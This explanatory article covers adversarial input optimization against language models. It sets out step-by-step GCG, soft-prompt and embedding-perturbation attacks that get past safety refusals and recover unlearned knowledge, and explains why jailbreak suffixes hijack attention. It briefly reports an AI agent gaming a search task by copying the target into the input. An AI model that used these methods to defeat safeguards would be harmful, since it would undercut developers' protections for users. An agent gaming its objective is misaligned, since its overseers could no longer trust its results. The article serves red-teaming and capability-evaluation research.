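# How the choice of search space shapes what input optimization finds in language models

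## What does it mean to search for an input that makes a model misbehave?

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it to answer usefully and to refuse certain requests, and before release they or outside evaluators want to know how it will respond to inputs nobody planned for. They can write such inputs by hand or use an algorithm to search for them, which is called input optimization. They choose an output the model should not produce and define a score for how close the model comes to producing it. The algorithm then keeps changing the input until the score is high. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed throughout.

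"The input" to a language model can mean more than one thing, because text goes through two conversions before the model computes anything with it. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A look-up table then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of up to several thousand numbers. The rest of the network uses these vectors to estimate the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, the software repeatedly picks a token and appends it to the text. Greedy decoding means picking the most probable token every time.

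An evaluator with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which measure how fast the score would change if each number in the input changed slightly. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and read the outputs.

### Four choices

The evaluator wants to maximize J(x) over inputs x in a set X. Setting this up takes four decisions that are easy to confuse. The search space is X, the set of inputs the optimizer may try. The parameterization is how the optimizer represents a candidate, whether as token choices, free vectors, or the weights of a second model that writes prompts. The objective is J. The optimizer is the procedure that gets from one candidate to a better one.

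People most often overlook the parameterization, which is the set of variables the optimizer adjusts. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, steered GPT-2 by placing a short sequence of trainable vectors before the input. When they adjusted the vectors directly, training was unstable and the results were slightly worse. So they instead trained a smaller matrix together with a large feedforward network that expands it into the vectors. This changed the parameterization but not which prefixes were allowed.

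Some requirements can be built into either X or J. An evaluator who wants readable prompts can restrict X to fluent text, or leave X alone and subtract a penalty for gibberish from J. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) puts the penalty in J and adds a bonus for variety so that the search does not keep returning the same strategy.

### Scoring a reply

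The standard objective is the log-probability of a chosen target reply. For a target y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ,

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Every term is a next-token probability, and one pass through the network yields all of them.

One harmless target is "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"), which Akar (2026) used in one experiment in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* when trying to get small models to answer English prompts in German. Suppose the target splits into seven tokens. The model might give "Hier" a probability of one in 100,000 after an ordinary English question, and each later token a probability of one half, once the German has started. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to about −15.7. If a suffix after the question raises all seven probabilities to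 0.9, the sum is −0.74. These numbers are invented, but it is realistic for the first token to account for most of the gap.

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) search for a prompt and an output that together score high on some criterion, such as a French prompt with an English continuation, on condition that the model produces the output under greedy decoding. Because this condition is either met or not, it has no useful gradient, so they replace it with the output's log-probability, which does. If the whole target has a probability above one half, each of its tokens must be the most probable one at its position, and greedy decoding is certain to produce it. A lower probability is often enough. The German example ends at 0.48, and greedy decoding would still produce it.

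A high-scoring prompt can still be worthless, because the easiest way to elicit almost any target is to tell the model to repeat it. Li and colleagues saw some training runs settle on such prompts. When Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that lead to a given output, they barred the prompt and the output from sharing tokens. An exact string is also a poor stand-in for most behaviors. An answer in German, for example, can begin in thousands of ways. Li and colleagues therefore also use rubrics, which pair a question about the reply with the answer they hope for. The objective is then the log-probability that a second model, acting as judge, assigns to that answer.

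Akar's results show how much the objective matters. With the German target string as the objective, a search over twenty-token suffixes got German answers to 36.7% of 30 test prompts from Gemma-2-2B and 83.3% from Qwen3-1.7B. Akar then changed only the objective, J, and kept the token space, the optimizer and the number of steps. The new objective rewarded suffixes that reproduced the internal activations the model has when someone adds a "German" direction to them by hand. The rates rose to 86.7% and 96.7%. The sample is small, with each prompt worth 3.3 points, but the rate on Gemma rose by 50 points. If Akar had tested only the first objective, readers could easily have attributed its lower rates to the token space.

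Much of the early work changed one of these parts and kept the others. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) fooled a news classifier by swapping single characters. It used the gradient to estimate the most damaging swap from one forward and one backward pass, instead of running the model on every possible swap. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) kept that estimate but changed the objective, so that one short sequence had to work on every input in a dataset. A single added word made one classifier label 99.43% of "entailment" examples as "contradiction". *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of search to draw out facts and skills that a model had learned in pretraining. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) replaced the prompt's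 tokens with a soft prompt, a few trained input vectors that need not match any token. On the largest model tested, with 11 billion weights, this did as well as retraining the whole model. Greedy coordinate gradient, the token search that later studies most often compare against, descends from HotFlip.

### How large the spaces are, and how they nest

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an input with twenty open positions can be filled in 128,000²⁰ ways, or about 10¹⁰², which is too many to try. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that this is vastly more than the number of particles in the known universe.

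If each of the 20 positions can instead hold any vector of width 4,096, a candidate is a list of 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 real numbers. There are infinitely many such lists, but the search is easier in one respect, because the optimizer can adjust all the numbers at once by small steps along the gradient. It can't do this with tokens, which have no intermediate values between them. The vectors also carry far more information, about 1.3 million bits at 16 bits per number, compared with about 340 bits for 20 tokens.

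These spaces are nested. Fluent texts are a small part of all token strings, and the look-up table maps each token string to one point in the space of all vector sequences. For a fixed J, the best achievable score therefore cannot fall as the search space widens from fluent text to token strings to free vectors, because the best input from each smaller space is still available in the larger one, with the same score. Li and Liang set out this ordering for discrete prompts and free embeddings, and extended it to vectors inserted at every layer of the network. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* puts full fine-tuning above all of these, proving that soft prompts and prefixes are strictly less expressive.

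One can almost never check a search's result against the true maximum, but Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, used a setting small enough to do so. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, then looked for a six-symbol prefix that would make the network predict well for a coin with bias 0.2. There are only 64 such prefixes of heads and tails, and they tried them all. A soft prefix of the same length beat the best of them. Prefixes built from blends of the two symbols or from arbitrary pairs of numbers did not reach optimal prediction; only prefixes from the full embedding space did. These are toy networks, but the token search was exhaustive, so an incomplete search cannot explain the gap.

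The nesting concerns the best achievable score, which an optimizer may not reach, and the literature sometimes confuses the two. Li and Liang trained free embeddings on a task of turning tables into sentences, got at most 62.2 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference texts), and wrote that this variant "upper bounds" what discrete prompts can do. The ideal soft prompt does bound them, at least on the objective it maximizes, but the score of 62.2 doesn't, because a better optimizer might have found better vectors. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) searched for prompts that would make a model output a given next-token distribution. Soft prompts generally came closer than token prompts, but different random starting points could give quite different results, especially when the prompt contained free vectors. A soft-prompt run from an unlucky start can easily score worse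 than a string that token search would have found.

A better J also doesn't guarantee more of the behavior. With the activation-matching objective at moderate strength, Akar found that replacing the twenty tokens with twenty free vectors raised the share of German answers from 53.3% to 96.7% on Gemma-2-2B, and from 80% to 93.3% on Qwen3-1.7B. At double the strength, Qwen's share fell from 96.7% with tokens to 70% with vectors, and many of the replies were empty. Akar reports that free vectors match the target activations more closely than any token suffix, so poor optimization probably didn't cause the drop. The most likely explanation is that the target was too extreme for the model to turn into text, and that the tokens did better because they could not get as close to it.

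The ordering holds only for inputs of equal length in the same position. A readable 200-token prompt is not in the space of 20-token strings, and may well beat all of them. An embedding perturbation is a change of limited size to the embeddings of an existing prompt. It covers a small region that may contain no other token string, so it ranks neither above nor below token search.

### What a result in one space implies for another

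If a search over fluent text finds a prompt that produces the behavior, the larger search spaces contain that prompt too. If no sequence of twenty vectors can produce the behavior, no twenty-token text can either, readable or not. Proving this would be very useful to a safety evaluator because it would rule out 10¹⁰² strings at once, but a failed search does not prove it. Wang and colleagues could not reach some distributions even with free vectors. This is decent evidence that no text of the same length reaches them, but it is only as good as the optimizer and the handful of starting points.

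The other two inferences are weaker. If free vectors produce the behavior, they may lie far from the vectors of any string a user could type. If text search fails, free vectors might still produce the behavior, and so might the text the search didn't try, which is most of it. An evaluator can reasonably treat a success with vectors as a warning and look harder for a text that works, but it would be a mistake to report that such a text exists before finding one.

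### Why an empty search is only a lower bound

Evaluators run these searches for two purposes. In red-teaming, they look for behavior the developer does not want. If the model complies with a request it should have refused, that output is the finding, and it does not much matter how odd the prompt was. In capability elicitation, they want to know the most a model can do on a task, for example whether it still has knowledge that its developers tried to remove. A correct answer counts only if it came from the model, but an optimized input might encode the answer itself, which is known as answer forcing. Che and colleagues guard against this by optimizing a single input to work across all prompts, since one input is unlikely to contain the answer to every prompt.

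For both purposes, if x̂ is the best input a search found, then J(x̂) is a lower bound on the maximum of J over X, and the search doesn't show how far below the maximum it lies. Shin and colleagues likewise describe prompting as giving a "lower bound" on the knowledge a model contains. Their prompts drew correct answers to 43.3% of a set of factual questions, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts. The additional facts had come from pretraining, but the earlier prompts had missed them. Pooling several methods, as the union success rate does, raises the lower bound but doesn't give an upper bound.

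Che and colleagues show how loose the bound can be. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model that scored 0.70 on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, and applied a technique for removing that knowledge. The score fell to 0.26, about the level of random guessing. The best of five input attacks raised it only to 0.28, while the best of six attacks that alter the model's activations or weights raised it to 0.66. This does not prove that some text would also have worked, since altering a model is different from prompting it. But an evaluator with only the five input attacks would have had good reason to think the knowledge was gone.

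## What can a search reach when the input may be any vector?

The largest input space lets the evaluator set the model's input vectors to any numbers, which requires white-box access. Lester and colleagues did this to teach a frozen model a task, but an evaluator can use the same procedure to seek a reply that developers trained the model not to give.

### How the search works

Suppose an evaluator uses a soft-prompt search to make a model's reply to an English question begin with "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:".

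1. Look up the embeddings of the question's tokens and place k extra vectors after them. The extra vectors can start as random numbers or as the embeddings of ordinary words.
2. Run the model on the question, the extra vectors and the target reply. Compute the loss L, which is minus the log-probability of the target.
3. Backpropagate, which means working backwards through the network with the chain rule to find how L would change with each number in the extra vectors.
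4. Move every number a small step in the direction that lowers L.
5. Repeat until the model produces the target or the budget runs out, then let it continue writing as usual.

With E for the question's embeddings, V for the extra vectors and α for the step size, the update that Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, settled on is

V ← V − α · sign(∇L(E, V)).

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so every number moves by exactly α. They also tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and a version that rescales the gradient, and found the sign update the most stable. One backward pass updates all k vectors together.

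An embedding perturbation changes the prompt's existing embeddings without adding positions. The evaluator adds a change δ to each embedding and optimizes only these changes. The evaluator usually limits the length of each δ to ε, so that the altered vector stays inside a ball of radius ε around the original. Projected gradient descent enforces this limit by shrinking any δ longer than ε back to length ε after every step. For example, if ε is 1 and a step produces δ = (0.9, 1.2), which has length 1.5, the optimizer replaces it with (0.6, 0.8).

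The radius ε limits how far the search can move each vector from its original token's embedding. If ε is less than half the distance from that embedding to its nearest neighbor, every vector in the ball is still closest to the original token, and the search only covers near-copies of one prompt. A larger ball can include vectors closest to other tokens, and without a limit the search can use any vector. In image recognition, researchers can choose ε small enough that people don't notice the change, but people don't see embeddings, so there is no similar way to choose ε for them. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit because they wanted to test the worst case, while developers who train models to resist attacks often set one. Even without a limit, the vectors may not move far in practice. If each update changes a coordinate by at most 0.001, a hundred updates can't change it by more than 0.1.

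The evaluator must also choose how many prompts the vectors have to work on. An individual attack minimizes L(Eᵢ, V) for a single prompt i and starts again for the next one. A universal attack looks for one V that minimizes the average over N prompts,

(1/N) · [L(E₁, V) + L(E₂, V) + … + L(E_N, V)].

Individual vectors are easier to fit than universal ones, but universal vectors make answer forcing harder, and the evaluator can test them on held-out prompts.

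### Models trained to refuse

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) carried out the first systematic attacks of this kind on safety-trained chat models in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*. Researchers working on token search had observed that a model that begins to comply usually continues, so the attacks targeted only an agreeable opening sentence. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced this opening. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the attacks succeeded for every harmful request in the test set, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes, though in some runs the model then got stuck repeating a phrase.

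In the 2024 study, Schwinn and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a second model judged whether the full reply was harmful. They attacked five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two of these had been trained with circuit breaking, a defense that teaches a model to disrupt its own internal processing when harmful content comes up. Individual attacks succeeded on every request for all five models and took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds of compute on average. Greedy coordinate gradient and three other methods that search for text prompts took about 210 to 2,200 seconds. On Llama-2, three of these four methods succeeded on at most 34.5% of requests. The fourth succeeded on all of them, but it needs a hand-made template for each model, and none existed for the two circuit-breaking models.

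The embedding attack's score was perfect partly because Schwinn and colleagues checked it at twenty points during each run and counted a success if any of the twenty replies was harmful. The universal attacks are more convincing. They were fitted to half of the requests and worked on 91.6% of the other half for Llama-2, and on 97.5% and 96.25% for the circuit-breaking models. Fine-tuning Llama-2 to remove its refusals reached 88.8% on the same held-out requests after 50 iterations. The universal attacks matched that after nine and needed no examples of harmful text. Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether the replies were correct.

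### Knowledge a model was trained to forget

The same study applied the method to unlearning, where developers try to remove knowledge from a trained model. Other researchers had fine-tuned a Llama-2 model to forget Harry Potter. On 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the fine-tuned model 3.6%. Vectors fitted to produce an agreeable opening that contained no hint of the answer raised the fine-tuned model's score to 30.9%.

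Repeated tries may explain most of this seemingly near-full recovery, since the original model had one try per question and the attacked model had up to twenty. When Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 random replies per question from the altered model, without any optimization, they got a correct answer for 27.8% of the questions. With 55 questions, the gap between that and the vectors' 30.9% is about two questions. The vectors did need fewer tries, and combining them with random sampling reached 38.2%.

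Using more vectors also recovered fewer answers. With a separate search for each question, one extra vector recovered 25.5% of the answers and twenty recovered 20%. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They suggest that with more numbers to adjust, the search fits the agreeable opening more closely but makes the answer after it worse.

On a second benchmark, TOFU, which tests unlearning of invented facts, the attacks raised word overlap with the correct answers from below 0.3 to at least 0.49. The number of vectors made little difference here.

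### Newer models

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran an embedding attack and eight fine-tuning attacks on 21 open models, including the Qwen3 family. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found that the embedding attack was "comparatively mild" and that a run cost seven to eight times as much as a fine-tuning attack. In 2024, the embedding attack had been both cheaper and stronger than fine-tuning.

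Part of the reversal probably comes from the setup. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations of each fine-tuning attack on each model, but only one of the embedding attack, because it takes so much compute. They also gave higher scores to specific and convincing replies, so vague compliance scored low. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for such experiments, lists bugs, inconsistent threat models and varying judging criteria as common problems in this literature.

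Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, compared soft prompts with a much cruder method that uses no gradient or target reply. It adds random Gaussian noise to the prompt's embeddings, runs the model, and draws new noise if the model refuses. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each method got the model to answer within twenty runs.

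| Model | No attack | Token search | Soft prompt | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 44 | 58 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | 78 | 95 | 93 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 65 | 75 | 100 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56 | 77 | 88 | 100 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 99 | 95 | 70 | 100 |

Soft prompts beat token search on five of the six models, but on Mistral they did worse than asking the model directly. The optimizer or the objective must have caused this failure, not the search space, because noise in the same kind of space unlocked everything.

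There are reasons to discount the noise results somewhat. Dubey and colleagues chose the amount of noise for each model after trying several amounts on a sample of requests, and the last seven requests on Qwen2.5 took up to 160 draws. Some of the requests that only noise unlocked were for medical plans or investment software, which are far from the most harmful things a model could produce. Even so, for these small models, inputs that get past a refusal seem to be common around an ordinary prompt. The best amount of noise ranged from 6% to 240% of the length of the prompt's embeddings, and beyond that amount the replies increasingly turned into gibberish. An evaluator who wants a specific output still needs a gradient, because noise can't be aimed at one.

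### Is any output out of reach?

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, approached the question with a proof. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Most current language models are stacks of layers of the form

g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

Jiang and Haghtalab prove that if f is continuous, the layer g(x) = x + f(LN(x)) can output any vector, given the right input. Here LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector so that its length stays below a fixed bound. The function f is the layer's main computation, and the x term is the residual connection, which carries the input forward unchanged.

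1. However large x is, LN(x) stays inside a fixed ball. A continuous function is bounded on such a ball, so f(LN(x)) is never longer than some number M.
2. Pick any output y. The goal is an x with x + f(LN(x)) = y, or equivalently x = y − f(LN(x)). Call the right-hand side F(x). The goal is now a point that F leaves where it is.
3. F(x) is never longer than the length of y plus M. So F maps the ball of radius R, where R is that sum plus 1, into itself.
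4. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from a solid ball into itself leaves at least one point in place. That point is an input that produces y.

An example with single numbers shows why this works. Let g(x) = x + 3 sin x, and let the desired output be 10. Then F(x) = 10 − 3 sin x, which always lies between 7 and 13. So F(x) is at least x when x = 7 and at most x when x = 13, which means F(x) must equal x somewhere in between. One such point is x ≈ 7.36.

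The argument extends to sequences of vectors, and a stack of surjective layers is itself surjective. But the argument requires the residual connection. Without it, softmax attention, which lets a model combine information from different positions, is not surjective in general. Its output is a weighted average, and for some parameter settings, enlarging an input vector shrinks its share of the average faster than the vector grows, so the output cannot become large.

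The proof does not depend on training. It holds for a safety-trained model and for one with random weights, so reaching an output is not evidence that the model had learned it. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this on GPT-2, a model from 2019. Their targets were 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, up to 37 words long, and 25 strings of random words. Working from left to right, they fitted one input vector for each output position, with 200 gradient steps per vector. All 45 searches succeeded, at about ten seconds per token. The news sentences cannot have been in GPT-2's training data, so the vectors supplied them.

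### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes control over the input vector at every position and concerns one output from each. A soft-prompt attack controls only a few positions, and after that the model continues from its own words. For this kind of step-by-step generation, Jiang and Haghtalab prove a limit on what any prompt can produce. Each layer can move a vector only a limited distance, so the final output at any position lies within some distance C of the input there. If the model's first output vector becomes its next input, the second output must lie within C of the first, so no prompt can produce a pair of outputs further apart than that.

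This does not identify any sentence that vectors can't elicit. A model picks tokens by comparing scores, and a limited region of output vectors may still contain, for every token, a vector that gives that token the highest score. The surjectivity theorem is also consistent with Wang and colleagues' failure to reach some next-token distributions, because an output vector of 4,096 numbers cannot specify every possible set of 128,000 probabilities, even if every output vector is reachable.

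The proof also gives no method for finding the input and no bound on how long a search would take. The GPT-2 searches were easy partly because each vector had only one output to match. Those searches also required the full target in advance. Someone who wants information they don't have can only force the opening of a response, as Schwinn and colleagues did, and hope the model supplies the rest.

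Finally, the theorem covers vectors, and almost no sequence of vectors matches a text prompt. When Schwinn and colleagues replaced their optimized vectors with the nearest real tokens, the attacks stopped working. Steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activations, is similarly limited. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under mild assumptions, the chance that any text prompt produces exactly the steered state is zero. They warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could do the same.

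The warning is sound, but the proof is about matching an internal state exactly, and different internal states can lead to the same reply. Akar's token suffixes, for instance, only approximated the effect of a "German" direction, but the model still often answered in German.

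## How does search over real tokens work, and what does it find?

Token search allows only strings of real tokens, so anyone who can send text to a model can use the strings it finds. But the optimizer has to swap whole tokens instead of taking small steps along the gradient, and most work on these methods is about choosing which swaps to try.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Suppose an evaluator puts 20 open token positions after an English question and wants the reply to begin "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:". With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 2.56 million ways to change a single token. Testing each one takes a pass through the network, so GCG tests only a few hundred per step.

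1. Start with filler, such as 20 exclamation marks. Run the model forward and backward once to get the gradient g of the loss at each position.
2. For every position and every token in the vocabulary, estimate how the loss would change if that token replaced the current one. The estimate is (e_new − e_old) · g, where e_new and e_old are the two tokens' embeddings.
3. Shortlist the k tokens with the lowest estimates at each position. With k = 256, this leaves 5,120 swaps.
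4. Draw some of these swaps at random, say 512. Run the model on each resulting suffix and compute its true loss.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest true loss, even if it is worse than the previous suffix, and repeat.

AutoPrompt, the earlier search by Shin and colleagues, works almost the same way as GCG, but it picks one position before each step and tests swaps only there. This restriction makes it much less effective. With the same number of tests per step, GCG got Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model, to produce the exact target string in 88 of 100 cases, while AutoPrompt did so in 25.

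To get past refusals, Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request. They didn't target "Sure" alone because a suffix can produce it by changing the subject, for example by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke. To find a universal suffix, they started with one request and added the next only once the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

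### Why the gradient is only a rough guide

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current token's embedding, but swapping in another token can move the embedding far from that point. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, the current token sat at 0, and moving to z changed the loss by z² − z. The slope at 0 is −1, so the gradient estimates a change of −z. For a token at 0.5, the estimate is −0.5 and the true change is −0.25, which is close enough to be useful. For a token at 3, the estimate is −3 but the loss rises by 6, so ranking the two swaps by the gradient puts the harmful one first.

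*TAO-Attack* (2026) describes the same flaw in general terms. Because the estimate is a dot product, a token can score well either by lying in the right direction or simply by being far away. *Faster-GCG* (2024) reports that the agreement between the ranking by gradient and the ranking by true loss was only 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement. Penalizing distant tokens raised it to 0.285. In *ADAPT* (2026), the swaps that lowered the loss were spread almost evenly over the gradient ranks, so a shortlist of the top-ranked swaps leaves out many good ones.

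This is why GCG uses the gradient only for the shortlist and lets the true loss decide.

### Searching for the output as well

GCG needs a fixed target output. Jones and colleagues did not have one because they were looking for any French prompt with any English continuation. Their algorithm, ARCA (autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent), optimizes the prompt and the output together. It cycles through the tokens of both, changing one at a time to raise the sum of a score for the prompt-output pair and the output's log-probability.

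The usual gradient estimate doesn't work for output tokens, because the gradient of the output's log-probability at one of its tokens reflects only how that token affects later tokens, not how probable the token itself is. For the last output token, the gradient is zero. ARCA computes each candidate token's own probability exactly, which takes one forward pass for the whole vocabulary, and uses gradients only to estimate the candidate's effect on later tokens. It averages gradients taken at several random tokens, since each estimate is less accurate for candidates farther from the token where the gradient was taken. Then, like GCG, it chooses among the best candidates by their exact scores.

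On two older models, GPT-2 (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), ARCA found more examples than AutoPrompt. One was the scrambled French "estchef tenant", which GPT-2 continued with "in the city". Jones and colleagues also ran ARCA with fixed outputs, such as the names of US senators, and found that GPT-2 continued "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott", who had left that office for the Senate. The joint search is most useful when nobody knows in advance which outputs to worry about.

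### Search without gradients

Random search is simpler still. It picks a position, tries a few random tokens there, and keeps the best one if it improves the score. It needs only the probability of the target, so it also works with black-box access if the provider returns probabilities.

*Claudini* (2026) compares 33 search methods at equal compute. The task was to make five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters produce ten random tokens, using a 15-token input. The average loss was 4.43 for GCG, 7.11 for ARCA and 9.24 for AutoPrompt, while the four gradient-free methods had losses between 10.51 and 15.73. So although the gradient poorly predicts the effect of any single swap, a shortlist built from it is still much better than random draws. The task puts some of these methods at a disadvantage, though. ARCA can't use its joint search when the output is fixed, and random search does better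 when the target is an English sentence, where each word makes the next more likely.

Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, tested how well random search works when the prompt contains no request. They filled the user's message with 100 exclamation-mark tokens and let the search change all of them. The 50 targets were openings of harmful replies from AdvBench, a common benchmark of harmful requests. At each step, the search moved to the next position, drew five tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, and kept the best only if it made the target more probable. The search was limited to 100,000 evaluations per target, or 200 visits and 1,000 draws per position.

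| Model | Attack success rate | Mean evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,182 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 62% | 33,536 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 38,229 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,272 |

A reply counted as a success if a judge model scored it 10 out of 10 for both harmfulness and fit to the target. The number of evaluations needed varied widely across targets, with standard deviations of 28,000 to 35,000.

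The scoring was generous because the judge saw the replies from the whole search path and only the best one counted, so each target had up to 20,000 chances. Even a judge that rarely errs will make some mistakes over that many replies. The final string, which has the lowest loss, also may not be the one that succeeded. For most targets the final string did reproduce the opening almost exactly, but this doesn't show what the model wrote next.

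The optimizer was also given the opening of the harmful reply, which already names the topic. The string therefore only had to make the model write a particular sentence, and 100 tokens are more than enough to encode one. The crudest way to encode it is to copy it into the input. GPT-5.5 did this in the *Claudini* experiments, where it was working as an agent to design a better search algorithm and noticed that the target was shorter than the input. In Rando and Vaiter's runs, the model did write everything after the opening, so the study is good evidence that these models often continue a harmful reply once they have begun it, even when nobody has asked for anything.

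Rando and Vaiter go further and call the strings "natural backdoors" that emerged during training. They point to the strings' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]).

It was far higher than for natural text of similar length, and the two distributions were clearly separate. This seems to give the claim little support, because a search that draws tokens uniformly, with no penalty for gibberish, will return improbable strings whatever the reason they work. A better test would run the same search on harmless targets. If it could force a weather report just as easily, the strings would show only that these models are easy to steer. Results with random targets suggest that this is the case, at least for stronger optimizers. The best search that Claude designed in the *Claudini* experiments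 reduced the loss on unseen random targets to 0.26 on Qwen2.5-7B.

Rando and Vaiter suspect that Gemma was the hardest to attack because of stronger safety training. Its larger vocabulary may also have helped, since a thousand draws cover about 3% of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens but only 0.4% of Gemma's 256,000. Vocabulary size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 has about 150,000 tokens and was no harder to attack than Llama-2.

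The search is much easier when the prompt also contains meaningful words. Rando and Vaiter cite an earlier random search that optimized only a suffix, alongside the actual request and a carefully written template. That search succeeded on every request in the same dataset with far fewer evaluations.

### Why do nonsense strings work?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models and found in each a direction in the internal activations along which activation is high when the model is about to refuse. Removing this direction largely stopped the refusals. They then added a suffix that stopped Qwen 1.8B Chat from refusing to 128 harmful requests. Activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level seen for harmless requests, but it stayed high with random suffixes of the same length. The eight attention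 heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally draw on the words of the request, but they drew on the suffix when it was present. Arditi and colleagues note that they tested only one suffix on one small model.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, repeated the analysis with 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma-2-2B and checked the main results on two other models. They traced the effect to the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. When they blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens, almost every attack that had worked now failed. Most still failed when the researchers also wrote the agreeable opening into the reply, so the suffix does more than produce that opening. Copying the attention outputs at these tokens from a successful run into a failed one made the attack work in most cases.

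The same mechanism helps explain why some suffixes work on many requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimized each suffix for a single request, yet most worked on more than 2% of 741 requests and the best on 20% to 60%. The more a suffix dominated the formatting tokens, the more requests it worked on. Adding this dominance to the objective made suffixes up to five times as universal, and damping it inside the model at least halved the suffixes' success. These interventions are stronger evidence than the correlation alone because they changed the outcome in both directions.

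These results leave open whether such a string works as a garbled instruction that the model can read, or as a pattern with no such meaning. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, tested this on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a set of answers instead of writing text. They looked for suffixes that turn a correct and confident "yes" into a "no", for example when Jev is asked whether a news item is about sports. The suffixes could not contain words about the subject, so the right answer stayed the same. An evolutionary search fitted one suffix per dataset to ten documents, using only the probabilities Jev returned. Across nine datasets, the suffixes flipped the answer for 122 of 264 held-out documents, or 46%.

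Shuffling the tokens of each suffix brought this down to zero. Shuffling would ruin an instruction too, however, so the result shows only that order matters. Other tests separate the two explanations better:

- Common prompt injections, including commands to give a particular answer, false claims about the right answer and forged Jev outputs, flipped none of 10,240 tests. If Jev obeyed instructions in the text, the commands should have worked best.
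- Deleting the word "question", which requests nothing, cut the flip rate to 4%.
- Liu and colleagues added a warning to the developer's question that told Jev to ignore instructions in the text. The flips rose to 155 of 264. On the datasets where they rose, the warning shared words with the suffix and seems to have completed the pattern.
- Jev answered the same question in a yes/no format and in a multiple-choice format. On five datasets, the suffixes fitted to the yes/no format never changed the multiple-choice answer, although both formats used the same text.

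These results favor a surface pattern as the explanation. Liu and colleagues think that the most effective suffixes resemble a second question about the answer label, which Jev confuses with the real one. But they built the suffixes mainly from a list of about 110 words, such as "question" and "classification", so many resemble broken English more than GCG's output. Jev is also not a chat model, and flipping a classification may work differently from getting past a refusal.

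### Larger and newer models

Most of these results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and some recent measurements suggest that token search does much worse on larger models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested GCG on AdvBench requests, with GPT-4o judging the replies. The attack's success rate was 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On coding requests, the success rate on GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3%.

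Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, but the three models come from three developers, and only the largest is a reasoning model. The search budget was also small, at 200 steps of 100 candidates, a fifth of what Rando and Vaiter allowed.

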